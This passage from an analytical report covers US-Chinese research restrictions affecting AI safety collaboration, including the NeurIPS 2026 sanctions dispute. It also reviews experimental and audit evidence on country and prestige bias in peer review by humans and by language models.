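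Song Guo Zheng, an immunologist at Ohio State University, admitted lying to obtain federal grants while concealing his links to a Chinese university and talent programme, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison in 2021. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber denied to investigators that he had joined a Chinese talent programme, though his contract promised up to $50,000 a month. A jury convicted him of lying and of tax offences. The National Institutes of Health pursued many more people without going to court. *Science* reported in 2023 that the agency had raised concerns about 246 scientists since 2018, and that 103 of them had lost their jobs.

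AI technology has also been stolen. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files on the chips and software Google uses to train AI models while he was working with Chinese technology companies.

The Zheng and Lieber cases strongly support disclosure rules, because both men hid money and affiliations. Neither was convicted of stealing research. Requiring disclosure of outside funding would not have stopped Ding, who took a company's secrets. These cases give the least support to restrictions on openly published joint work, since China can read the results whoever writes them.

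Supporters answer that a collaborator learns things that never appear in the paper, such as which approaches failed and how to get the equipment working. This also worried the Corson panel. Republican investigators on a House committee made the same argument in September 2025. They found about 1,400 recent papers that had both Defense Department funding and Chinese partners, and said that more than half involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry. A count of papers doesn't show what anyone learned, but some of these partners would be a concern under the Corson panel's criteria too. For AI safety, the argument depends on the project. A lab learns nothing when outsiders run code it has released, but a visitor could learn a lot from a year on a company's training team.

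### Objections

Critics dispute the decision to target universities. If the Corson panel was right that universities leak little, the rules will prevent little while burdening everyone who works there. The panel expected the risk to grow as university research moved closer to applications, which has happened in AI. Even so, the trade secrets in the Ding case came from a company.

A second complaint is that most China Initiative defendants were of Chinese heritage, 130 of 148 by *MIT Technology Review*'s count. A programme aimed at the Chinese government would probably produce such a disparity even if every decision were fair, because that government often recruits among people with family or professional ties to China. Showing bias would require comparing people with similar undisclosed ties to China and to another country, such as France, or comparing Chinese and non-Chinese researchers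 who had concealed the same sort of contract. The way the programme was run makes such comparisons difficult.

The vagueness of the rules may do more damage than what they actually prohibit. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". Ren Mengye of New York University told the same outlet that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Neither the CHIPS Act nor NSDD-189 forbids such a talk. Interviews can't establish how common this caution is, but several studies have measured how investigations affected scientists' output and collaborations.

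### The science agreement and the rules of 2025 and 2026

The United States and China signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in 1979 and renewed it for decades with little controversy. It lapsed in August 2024, after two short extensions. That December, the two governments signed a new five-year version, backdated to August. The new version is narrower, covering basic research between government agencies and excluding critical and emerging technologies such as AI. It also adds terms on researchers' safety and on sharing data in both directions. The agreement therefore doesn't directly support AI safety projects, though it doesn't forbid them.

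American measures since then mostly restrict money, data and the use of Chinese products.

| Measure | What it restricts | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury rule on outbound investment | Money: American investment in some Chinese AI companies | In force since January 2025 |
| Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act | People, money and technology: joint AI research with Chinese organisations, and trade in AI technology | Introduced in the Senate in January 2025 |
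| National Institutes of Health rule on sensitive data | Reading: access from China to controlled biomedical databases | In force since April 2025 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Use: federal agencies' use of AI from China and other named countries | Introduced in both chambers in June 2025 |
| SAFE Research Act | Money: federal grants to researchers with recent ties to certain foreign organisations | Passed by the House in September 2025 as part of a defence bill; left out of the final law that December |
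| Disclosure rules for companies that use Chinese models | Use: reporting duties on American companies | Under consideration by the Trump administration in November 2026 |

The Decoupling Act and the SAFE Research Act would matter most for joint work. The Decoupling Act, from Senator Josh Hawley, would prohibit Americans from doing AI research with Chinese organisations, with no exception for safety research. The SAFE Research Act would count co-authorship as a tie, so a Berkeley professor could lose federal funding over an openly published paper with a Chinese co-author. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

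The rules on use are more relevant to the engineer considering whether to install AgentDoG. The No Adversarial AI Act would generally require federal agencies to avoid a Chinese safety tool even if American tests showed it was the best available. The bill allows exceptions, including for research and evaluation, so agency scientists could still study the tool.

### IEEE and Huawei, 2019

Publishers have twice applied American sanctions to Chinese researchers more strictly than the law required. They had some reason to be nervous, because the Treasury's sanctions office once ruled that journals needed government permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The office reversed itself in 2004, which left the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large American professional body,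 free to keep reviewing and editing work from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to the Entity List. IEEE then told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review papers or handle them as editors. A manuscript under review is unpublished technical information, so IEEE's lawyers feared that sending one to a Huawei engineer might count as an illegal export. Huawei staff could still join IEEE, attend its conferences and submit papers.

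Chinese scientists protested as soon as the instruction leaked. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, publicly resigned from two IEEE editorial boards. IEEE asked the Commerce Department what the rules required, and within days announced that Huawei employees could review and edit again. When something similar happened seven years later, The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) described IEEE's reversal as a forced retreat.

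### NeurIPS, 2026

On 23 March 2026, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which belongs to a California-based foundation, published a handbook for authors. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the handbook treated peer review and publication as "services", which the foundation could not provide to anyone representing a sanctioned organisation. The handbook linked to a search tool on the US Treasury's website for identifying these organisations.

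The mistake was linking to a tool that searches several lists at once, because the lists have different legal consequences. Americans may do almost no business with anyone on the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons. Another list names companies that Washington associates with China's military and surveillance industries, and the only restriction is that Americans may not invest in their securities. Huawei and the AI company SenseTime are on this investment list. Anyone who followed the link would have found their names and wrongly concluded that NeurIPS could not review their papers.

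The reaction in China was fast. Tang (2026) reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". The China Computer Federation also called for a boycott, and some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee reviewing. Outside China, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no connection to a listed organisation, announced in protest that she would not review for NeurIPS that year.

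On 27 March, four days after the handbook appeared, the organisers apologised and changed the link. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the foundation and its lawyers had misunderstood each other, and that the foundation had never intended to restrict participation beyond what the law required. The corrected policy applies to the list of Specially Designated Nationals, so some Chinese organisations remain excluded. According to Tang, the list has about 873 Chinese entities. They include trading and shipping firms accused of helping Iran or Russia, and few of the entities are likely to submit machine-learning papers.

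The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) issued its sanctions on the same day as the apology. Under its *Statement* (2026), CAST would no longer fund travel to NeurIPS, and applicants for its project funding could not list NeurIPS 2026 papers among their representative achievements. It would still recognise the papers' academic influence if Chinese scientific societies evaluated them. The press often overstates the sanctions by reporting that CAST stopped recognising NeurIPS papers altogether. The Wire China found in April that CAST had kept the sanctions in place despite the correction.

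The exact wording may have mattered less to young scientists in China than the signal it sent. A former area chair, a senior role overseeing peer review, told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another researcher couldn't decide whether to submit, partly because his co-authors worked in different countries and faced different pressures.

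Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, counted 7,896 papers in the main programme and put attendance at about 35,000 across Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. In 2025, the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Accepted papers thus rose by 49%. If the acceptance rate stayed about the same, there were about 32,000 submissions in 2026.

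So the boycott was not large enough to shrink NeurIPS, but it may still have reduced Chinese participation. The totals aren't broken down by country, so growth elsewhere could hide a fall. Chinese participation had been high before the boycott. According to an analysis cited by The Wire China, China overtook the United States in papers presented in 2025. Some Chinese scientists stayed involved. The organising committee included a tutorial chair from Peking University, and another member, the research scientist Lijun Wu, argued publicly that Chinese researchers shouldn't tie their fate to rules that others write.

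In the longer term, the dispute may change where Chinese researchers publish. CAST redirected its travel money to domestic conferences and to foreign ones that it considers respectful of Chinese scholars. In the weeks after the dispute, national scientific bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive. If good safety papers move to Chinese conferences because of the dispute, fewer American readers will come across them.

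### China's own restrictions

Beijing also limits what leaves the country, and it has focused most on people. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain one of them and use the case in negotiations. The second fear had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of a Huawei executive at American request. In March 2026 China went further and barred two executives of the AI agent company Manus from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the company's sale to Meta, according to a Reuters report in *The Standard*.

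When researchers decline invitations because of travel advice, outsiders can easily mistake this for a lack of interest. If a Shanghai researcher politely declines an American organiser's invitation to a safety workshop, the organiser doesn't usually learn why.

China also restricts foreign access to its research. In spring 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from parts of its collection, including dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. It cited Chinese rules on sending data abroad. The new American limits on biomedical databases are similar, and the two governments give similar reasons. For AI safety the loss is probably modest, because most of the papers that Chinese groups want foreigners to read are freely available in English. It matters more to someone investigating a group's background, for instance by reading the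 doctoral thesis behind a method.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. A released tool such as AgentDoG would apparently be exempt. A safety method that a Chinese company had never published might not be, which would give the company a reason to keep it private or to publish it quickly. American export rules also exempt published information, so both governments treat open papers as something they can't usefully control.

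### Whether the findings are true

Almost none of these rules depend on whether a research result is true. The Corson panel asked whether research would help the Soviet military. The Wolf Amendment applies according to who funds the work and who the partner is. The Commerce Department adds universities to the Entity List because of what they might do with American technology.

Of these rules, the disclosure rules come closest to helping readers judge a study's reliability. A reader who knows that a government or company paid for a study can ask whether the sponsor had a stake in its conclusion, as readers of drug trials do. But the rules apply only to people who seek American federal money, so they don't cover the funding of a paper written entirely at Fudan. They also treat a hidden contract as a breach whether or not it affected the science. The charges against Lieber, for example, did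 not allege that his chemistry was wrong.

An engineer who marks down a safety paper because its authors' university is on the Entity List is treating a judgement about military ties as a judgement about accuracy. Sanctions can even be a sign of technical skill, since the Commerce Department would worry less about a laboratory with weak engineers.

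## Experiments that change or hide the author's country

Researchers can test whether readers rate work lower because of its country of origin by giving people the same text and changing only the country named on it. Since the text is identical, any consistent gap in the ratings comes from the label. The test can't show why the label matters, because a reader who dislikes the country and a reader who treats it as statistical evidence of quality may give the same low score.

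Other experiments hide the authors' names and affiliations from some reviewers but not others. This tests everything in the byline at once, including the fame of the authors and their university, so the effect of their country is harder to isolate. The advantage is that the papers and the decisions are usually real.

### The same abstract with a different country

In *Does a research article's country of origin affect perception of its quality*, Harris, Macinko and colleagues (2015) asked 899 American public-health academics to rate four abstracts of published health studies. Each abstract named a university in Britain or Germany for about half of the participants and one in Malawi or Ethiopia for the rest. The invitation called the study a speed-reading test, partly to disguise its purpose. Participants spent an average of between 70 and 110 seconds on an abstract. They then scored, from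 1 to 10, the strength of the evidence and how likely they were to recommend the abstract to a colleague.

The country made a detectable difference to one of the eight scores. Participants were more willing to recommend a drug trial when it came from a rich country (mean score 6.05, against 5.68 for a poor country). The odds of a higher score were 1.28 times as great, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.62. For the other three abstracts, recommendation scores were slightly higher when the country was poor. If the eight comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. Harris and colleagues had strongly expected a bias and acknowledged that the result was less dramatic than they had anticipated.

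Two years later, Harris and others published a more sensitive experiment. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, a systematic review by Skopec, Issa and colleagues (2020), describes it. 347 clinicians in England rated the same four abstracts twice, four weeks apart, and the sources were switched between rich and poor countries in the meantime. Comparing each clinician's two sets of ratings removes the large differences between harsh and generous raters. Fewer than 1% of the clinicians mentioned noticing the switch.

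On a scale of 0 to 100, a rich-country label raised the clinicians' ratings of an abstract's relevance by 4.5 points, their willingness to recommend it by 3.1, and their ratings of the strength of its evidence by 1.4. The confidence interval for the last figure included zero. An English doctor may have good reason to find an American trial more relevant than a Malawian one, because the patients and hospitals are more like those in England. There is less excuse for rating the evidence in an identical text as stronger, and that was the smallest of the three effects.

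The labels differed in university as well as country. According to Healthcare Economist, the universities included Harvard and Freiburg on one side and Addis Ababa and Mzuzu on the other. Some of the difference may be due to Harvard's name.

Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, separated the two. They surveyed 4,147 scientists in astronomy, cardiology, materials science, political science, psychology and public health, and registered their analysis plan in advance so they couldn't pick the most striking analysis afterwards. Each scientist rated one abstract, which carried the name of an elite American university, a lower-ranked American one, or a lower-ranked one in southern or eastern Europe, Latin America, Asia, Africa or the Middle East.

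The author's country made almost no difference to the ratings, which ran from 4 to 20 and combined originality, credibility, significance and clarity. Across the six fields, the 99% confidence interval ruled out a gap much larger than a quarter of a point between American and foreign universities of similar rank. Nielsen and colleagues also made 36 comparisons within single fields. Two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and in one of those the elite universities received lower ratings.

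These results are more consistent than they first appear. A quarter of a point is about 1.6% of Nielsen and colleagues' scale, so their survey could not have ruled out an effect as small as the one on the English clinicians' ratings of evidence. The clearer effects in England were on relevance and recommendation, which the abstract ratings in the larger survey didn't include. Harris and colleagues planned their 2015 trial to detect differences of 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, so it could easily have missed an effect on recommendations as small as the one in England. Readers seem to judge a text's quality much the same wherever it comes from, but they may be slightly less willing to recommend work from a poor country, which matters because uptake depends on people recommending work to others.

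There is less evidence about the decision to read a paper. Nielsen and colleagues asked participants whether they would open the full text if they came across the abstract online. In public health, the odds of a yes were about a third lower when the abstract came from a foreign university than when it came from an American one of similar rank. This could be due to chance, though the 2015 trial was in the same field. Across all six fields, the estimates for this question and a similar one about conference selection were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Nielsen and colleagues also point out that some scientists may discard work from less reputable places before reading the abstract. Their survey could not detect this, because every participant had agreed to read one.

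People's quick associations favour rich countries more than their ratings do. *Measuring the bias against low-income country research* describes an implicit association test, a computer task that measures how fast people sort words into paired categories. The 321 health professionals and researchers who took it sorted words faster when "credible", "useful" and similar words shared a category with rich countries than with poor ones. The average difference was 0.57 on a standardised scale where zero means no difference, much larger than any effect on the ratings of abstracts. Such an association may have little effect on someone who reads the text but more on someone scrolling through a list of titles and affiliations.

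### Real submissions with the authors hidden

The American Heart Association received about 13,500 abstracts a year for its annual meeting between 2000 and 2004. Reviewers could see the authors' names and institutions in the first two years but not in the last three. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (Ross, Gross and colleagues, 2006) compared acceptance rates between the two periods.

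| Source of the abstract | Accepted with authors visible | Accepted with authors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| All other countries | 22.6% | 23.7% |
| Other countries, English-speaking | 31.1% | 28.8% |
| Other countries, not English-speaking | 20.9% | 22.8% |
| Highly prestigious US academic institutions | 51.3% | 38.8% |
| Non-prestigious US academic institutions | 32.6% | 29.0% |

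The gap between American and foreign abstracts fell from 18 points to 10. Unless reviewers often guessed the country, knowing it can't explain much of the remaining gap. American abstracts may have been better on average, better suited to an American meeting, or written in more fluent English.

The gap between prestigious and non-prestigious American institutions also fell by about half. Some of what looks like a preference for the United States may therefore be a preference for famous institutions, many of which are American. Abstracts were not randomly assigned to open or blinded review, so other changes after 2001 could have contributed to the declines.

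From 2019, the journal *Functional Ecology* randomly assigned about 3,700 submitted papers to either single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are, or double-blind review, in which they don't. Fox, Meyer and Aimé (2023), in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*, found that under single-blind review, authors in richer countries got better scores and more invitations to revise their papers, as did authors in countries where people speak English well. Under double-blind review, the groups did about equally well.

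In *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (2023), Fox describes this as a bonus for authors from rich countries rather than a penalty for authors from poorer ones, because the latter did no worse when reviewers could see who they were. The distinction matters less when a journal can publish only a certain number of papers, since a bonus for one group then takes places from the other.

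The blinding was also far from perfect. About 60% of reviewers who were not told the authors' identity said they knew or suspected it, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right, so perfect blinding might have made a larger difference. A reanalysis of the same data, *Editors Are Biased Too* (2024), found bias among editors as well. Among papers with high scores, they tended to favour those whose first author was a man from a very highly developed country.

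The experiment closest to AI research took place at WSDM 2017, a computer-science conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split the reviewers into two groups of 121, only one of which could see the authors' identities. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group. They used the blinded reviewers' scores to measure a paper's quality, then tested what else predicted a favourable score from the reviewers who could see the authors' identities.

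A top-50 university multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.58, a famous author by 1.63, and a leading technology company by 2.10. For a paper with a 30% chance of a favourable score, a top university would raise the chance to about 40% and a leading company to about 47%. After Tomkins and colleagues accounted for these factors, American papers had no detectable advantage (odds ratio 1.01). Reviewers also showed no significant preference for papers from their own country.

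The figure of 1.01 is only weak evidence that American papers have no advantage. Skopec and colleagues give its confidence interval as 0.66 to 1.55, so being American could change a paper's 30% chance to anything from 22% to 40%. The comparison also groups all other countries together, which could hide a penalty for Chinese papers among German and Canadian ones. But the list of top universities was worldwide, so a highly ranked Chinese university could have shared in the advantage.

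Before reviewing, WSDM committee members bid for the papers they wanted. Bidding resembles the engineer's choice of what to read, because members could bid after seeing little more than a title. Those who could also see the authors bid for about a fifth fewer papers and favoured those from top universities and companies, but not American papers. So at this conference, a well-known affiliation attracted bids as well as better scores, and the country had no visible effect on either.

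Reviewers may lean on affiliations because papers are hard to judge. The scores two blinded WSDM reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes another study of prestige bias, in which reviewers disagreed more when they couldn't see who the authors were. That study treated the disagreement as a loss of reliability, but if reviewers agree partly because they admire the same universities, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

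Being foreign doesn't always hurt an author. In the late 1980s, the economist Rebecca Blank ran a randomised trial on 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*. According to Tomkins and colleagues, foreign authors in the trial did better when reviewers knew who they were.

### From poor countries to rival ones

None of these experiments isolates work from China. Skopec and colleagues searched five databases in June 2018 and, among 3,501 titles, found only three randomised, controlled studies of geographic bias in any form. Those were the English clinicians' experiment, the WSDM trial, and a study of whether doctors prefer an article from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to one from the *Southern Medical Journal*. In their later survey, Nielsen and colleagues treated lower-ranked foreign universities from several continents as a single group. Peer-review records from machine-learning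 conferences cover many Chinese authors, but those authors' countries were not randomly assigned.

The results for poor countries may not apply to rival ones. A reader who doubts a study from Malawi probably suspects that the researchers lacked money, equipment or training. Few AI researchers would suspect that of Tsinghua. They are more likely to doubt a Tsinghua study because they think its authors have a stake in the result. That stake varies with the subject, so an experiment that used abstracts about astronomy could miss these doubts.

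These experiments may also have come too early to detect any suspicion that political tension creates. The WSDM trial took place before the China Initiative, and Nielsen and colleagues collected their data in late 2019, before the pandemic and the dispute over sanctions at NeurIPS.

Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by attributing the same safety paper's abstract to a university in Shanghai, Seoul or the American Midwest, with all three universities of similar rank. The Seoul version would help separate suspicion of a rival from the effect of distance alone, though a belief that Chinese research is less reliable could still look like suspicion. Researchers should also record whether participants open the paper or run its code, since quality ratings seem to be the least sensitive measure.

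Finding enough participants would be harder. Suppose 50% of readers would open the American version and 40% the Shanghai one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 390 people for each version, or nearly 1,200 in all. At the 7% response rate that Nielsen and colleagues estimated for their survey, this would take about 17,000 invitations, probably more than the number of people who work on AI safety. The researchers could instead invite machine-learning researchers in general, or have each person rate versions from different countries several weeks apart, as the English clinicians did.

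Such experiments would also have to disguise their purpose. Someone who sees "Shanghai" on an abstract in a survey about research quality may guess what the survey is for, and people who think they are being tested for prejudice tend to hide it. One solution is to describe the survey as a speed-reading test. Nielsen and colleagues showed each person only one abstract, so that participants had nothing to compare it with, but they acknowledged that names like Harvard might still have revealed the purpose. They also suspected that the most biased scientists would be the least likely to take part. Both problems would make the measured bias too small. Reviewers of real submissions have less reason to adjust their behavior for an experimenter, which may be one reason some of the blinding studies found larger effects.

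### Language models as readers

Language models now do some of this reading. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, cite an estimate that models may have substantially modified up to 17% of the sentences in reviews at top computer-science conferences. They also describe a 2025 trial at the machine-learning conference ICLR in which 27% of reviewers revised their reviews after feedback from a model. Some researchers also use models to decide which papers to open. At the large Chinese technology company whose AI agent reports daily on American safety discussion, for example, the agent may determine which findings the staff hear about.

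*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) directly tested the effect of a Chinese label, though on opinions rather than research. The study used four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, a model from the French company Mistral, and the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. Each model wrote 50 statements on each of 24 political, social and health topics, for a total of 4,800. All four then rated their agreement with every statement under ten source conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The conditions included no source, "a person", and a person from China, France or the United States.

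When Germani and Spitale gave no source, the models agreed with each other's statements more than 90% of the time on average. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement, most of all in DeepSeek, the Chinese model, where it fell by 6% across all topics and by 24% on politics and international relations. On those political topics, agreement fell by 14% for Grok 2 and by 3% for o3-mini. Mistral's fell by about 5%, which was not statistically significant.

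Germani and Spitale conclude that the models expect people to share their government's position and mark down statements that depart from it, so these drops don't look like ordinary distrust. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty a score of 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its stated reason was that the statement conflicted with the position expected of someone from China. Similarly, Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of publicly funded healthcare 95%, then 0% when the source was "a person from the USA", because the statement didn't fit the American system.

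If so, a Chinese label should matter little for most technical papers, because governments have no official position on how best to monitor an AI agent. The experiment offers some support, since the label had no visible effect on environmental topics. The danger is greater for politically awkward findings. A model with this tendency might mark down a Chinese paper reporting that a leading Chinese system is unsafe. A careful human reader would tend to give that paper more credit, because authors who publish a result against their own country's interests are unlikely to have invented it to please their government.

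Howell and colleagues attached invented authors to ten recent articles from the journal *PNAS* and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini assess each article as an editor and as a reviewer. The invented authors had 40 different names and came from Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities in the same states. The researchers repeated every combination 50 times for each of five questions and, with some anonymous versions for comparison, collected 402,500 responses.

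Papers from the little-known universities got lower quality scores in every field. Showing the model any author cut its recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter. The differences in rejection between famous and little-known universities were smaller, and most weren't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The audit can't show how the model treats foreign institutions, because all four universities were American. Some of the invented authors had Chinese names, but Howell and colleagues grouped these with Indian and Asian American names because the results varied little among them. That is weak evidence against a penalty for Chinese names, though a Chinese name at Stanford signals something very different from an affiliation in Shanghai. Howell and colleagues also describe another group's audit of nine models on machine-learning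 papers, which found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions. Some biases barely appeared in the scores the models gave but were visible in the probabilities they had assigned to each possible score, so a model's final scores can look fair even when it favours certain authors.

Germani and Spitale, and Howell and colleagues, tested models from 2024 and early 2025. The models in use at the end of 2026 are far more capable but not necessarily less biased, so the tests need repeating on current models. Repeating them is much easier than recruiting 1,200 scientists. An engineer who uses a model to sort new papers could give it the AgentDoG abstract a few hundred times, naming Shanghai AI Lab as the source in half of the runs and an American lab in the rest, and compare the scores.

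Deleting the affiliations may not hide a paper's origin from a model. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers without being told, apparently because its training data included earlier versions or press coverage. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising the papers.

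## Borderline decisions at a machine-learning conference

Researchers submit many AI safety papers to machine-learning conferences. One of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), publishes its reviews and decisions even for papers it rejects. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, used this record to audit the conference's borderline decisions. They collected 31,711 submissions from 2019 to 2025 and examined which authors' borderline papers were more likely to be accepted. Without a randomised experiment, they needed another way to distinguish bias from differences in quality.

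### How an area chair decides

At least three reviewers normally score each ICLR paper. An area chair, an experienced researcher who handles a batch of papers, then recommends acceptance or rejection. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of the 13,763 papers it decided on for that year's conference, or 39%.

Very high or very low scores usually decide whether a paper is accepted. When they don't, the area chair weighs the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply. For the 2025 conference, ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines* also required area chairs to meet online with the reviewers of every borderline paper. More senior chairs help with the hardest cases. Review is double-blind, and ICLR doesn't show area chairs the authors' identities.

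Luck plays a large part in which papers a conference accepts. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) simulated a second round of reviewing for ICLR 2020 and estimated that only 66% of accepted papers would get in again.

Ibrahim and colleagues put each year's scores on a common scale and found the score at which a paper had a 50% chance of acceptance. They counted the 10,416 papers within half a standard deviation of that score as borderline. The chance of acceptance still ranged from 12% at the bottom of this band to 86% at the top, so they compared papers with equal scores.

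### Testing for a higher bar

If chairs accept one group's papers less often than other papers with the same scores, the reason could be bias or something the chairs know that the scores leave out, such as how convincingly the authors replied to reviewers.

Another approach is to compare how each group's accepted papers do later. If a group faces a higher bar, only its stronger papers get through, so they should do better on average. This comparison can mislead too, because averages can differ even when the bar is the same. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) imagine a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay, and in the other 64%, because the first group has more very safe borrowers. The average repayment rate reveals little about the borrowers who only just qualified, a problem known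 as infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) found that this problem can produce misleading results in practice.

Gaebler and Goel proved that the two comparisons, of how often each group's papers are accepted and how well the accepted papers do, work much better together. If both groups face the same bar, the generally stronger group has its papers accepted more often, and its accepted papers do better. A group whose papers are accepted less often but do better once accepted must therefore have faced a higher bar.

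The proof assumes that as estimated quality rises, the group's share of the candidates at that quality either keeps rising or keeps falling. This is roughly true when the two groups are about equally easy to judge. In Gaebler and Goel's counterexample, a bank can tell good borrowers from bad more easily in one group. That group gets fewer loans (38% against 50%) and repays a larger share of them (67% against 62%), although the bank applies the same 50% rule to both. Ibrahim and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing how widely scores varied within each group, and found little difference.

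Their version of the test is looser than the original. It compares acceptance among papers with equal scores instead of among all papers, and it has to use proxies for quality, mainly later citations and, for rejected papers, the standing of the venue that eventually published them. They registered 27 comparisons in advance, covering country, institutional prestige and gender.

### Country and prestige

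The audit's country comparison is between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries and all others. Its prestige comparison is between papers with at least one author at a top-25 computer-science institution and papers with none. In the table, a minus sign means a disadvantage for the group named at the top of the column, and "points" are percentage points.

| Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison | Papers from outside Western, rich democracies | Papers with no author at a top-25 institution |
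|---|---|---|
| Acceptance at equal scores, to 2025 | +0.4 points | −0.9 points |
| Same, where a preprint revealed the authors | −2.6 points | −3.4 points |
| Same, where no preprint did | +1.8 points | −0.2 points |
| Later citations of accepted papers | +0.045 standard deviations | −0.073 standard deviations |
| Acceptance at equal scores, 2026 | −1.5 points | −2.8 points |

Papers from outside the West showed no overall disadvantage. Their advantage of 0.4 percentage points amounts to four extra acceptances per thousand borderline papers, and chance could easily explain it. Ibrahim and colleagues shuffled the country labels among papers from the same year thousands of times in each half of their data, and more than half of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one. Their simulations suggest that a study of this size can measure an acceptance gap only to within about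 four percentage points, so it could have missed a modest disadvantage.

The accepted papers from outside the West later drew slightly more citations. That alone would suggest that chairs held them to a higher standard, but chairs didn't accept borderline papers from outside the West less often. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since authors in a country with many researchers may get more citations from compatriots.

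The evidence of a gap is stronger for prestige. Chance could explain the gap up to 2025, since 27% of shuffles matched it, but only 3% matched the larger gap in 2026. However, accepted papers from less prestigious institutions later received fewer citations, whereas a higher bar for those institutions would produce more.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chairs may treat a famous institution as evidence of quality. If that belief is accurate, chairs will accept fewer papers from other institutions, and those they do accept won't do unusually well later. This would be the statistical discrimination Phelps described, which the two-part test can't detect. Papers from famous institutions may also attract more citations than equally good papers from elsewhere, which could hide a higher standard for everyone else.

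Earlier studies of ICLR found conflicting effects of institutional prestige. Tran and colleagues found that coming from a top-ten university helped a paper as much as an extra 0.15 points on its average review score, with most of the effect coming from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell. But *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) matched similar borderline papers and found that the odds of acceptance were 0.82 times as high for those from high-ranking institutions (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00).

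Different definitions of prestige may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues rank institutions by their past ICLR papers, which favours large company labs. Ibrahim and colleagues count company labs as outside the top 25, so a paper written entirely at Google DeepMind falls into the less prestigious group, and one written entirely at Shanghai AI Lab presumably does too.

### What the country grouping hides

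The country comparison is a crude way to look for suspicion of China, because it groups Chinese papers with Indian and Iranian ones. If chairs favoured the other papers in the group, the average could hide a penalty for Chinese papers. Ibrahim and colleagues released the list of countries separately, so the appendix doesn't show how they classified Japan, South Korea and Singapore. These countries would be the most useful comparison because they are distant but not rivals.

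The audit also classifies papers with authors in several countries inconsistently. If a paper has a bibliographic record, the audit uses the most common country among the authors' affiliations. Otherwise, it counts the paper as non-Western if even one author is outside the West. A paper by two people at Stanford and one at Tsinghua could therefore count as Western or non-Western, depending on whether it has a record. A Chinese citizen working at Stanford counts as Western either way.

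The audit also does not separate safety papers from the rest, so an average over all machine-learning papers could easily miss doubts that arise only on politically sensitive subjects.

### How preprints undo blind review

ICLR lets authors post a paper online under their own names during review. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that authors had posted 1,486 of 10,297 submissions from 2018 to 2022, about one in seven, this way before the reviewing deadline. An area chair may have come across the preprint and know who wrote it without breaking any rule.

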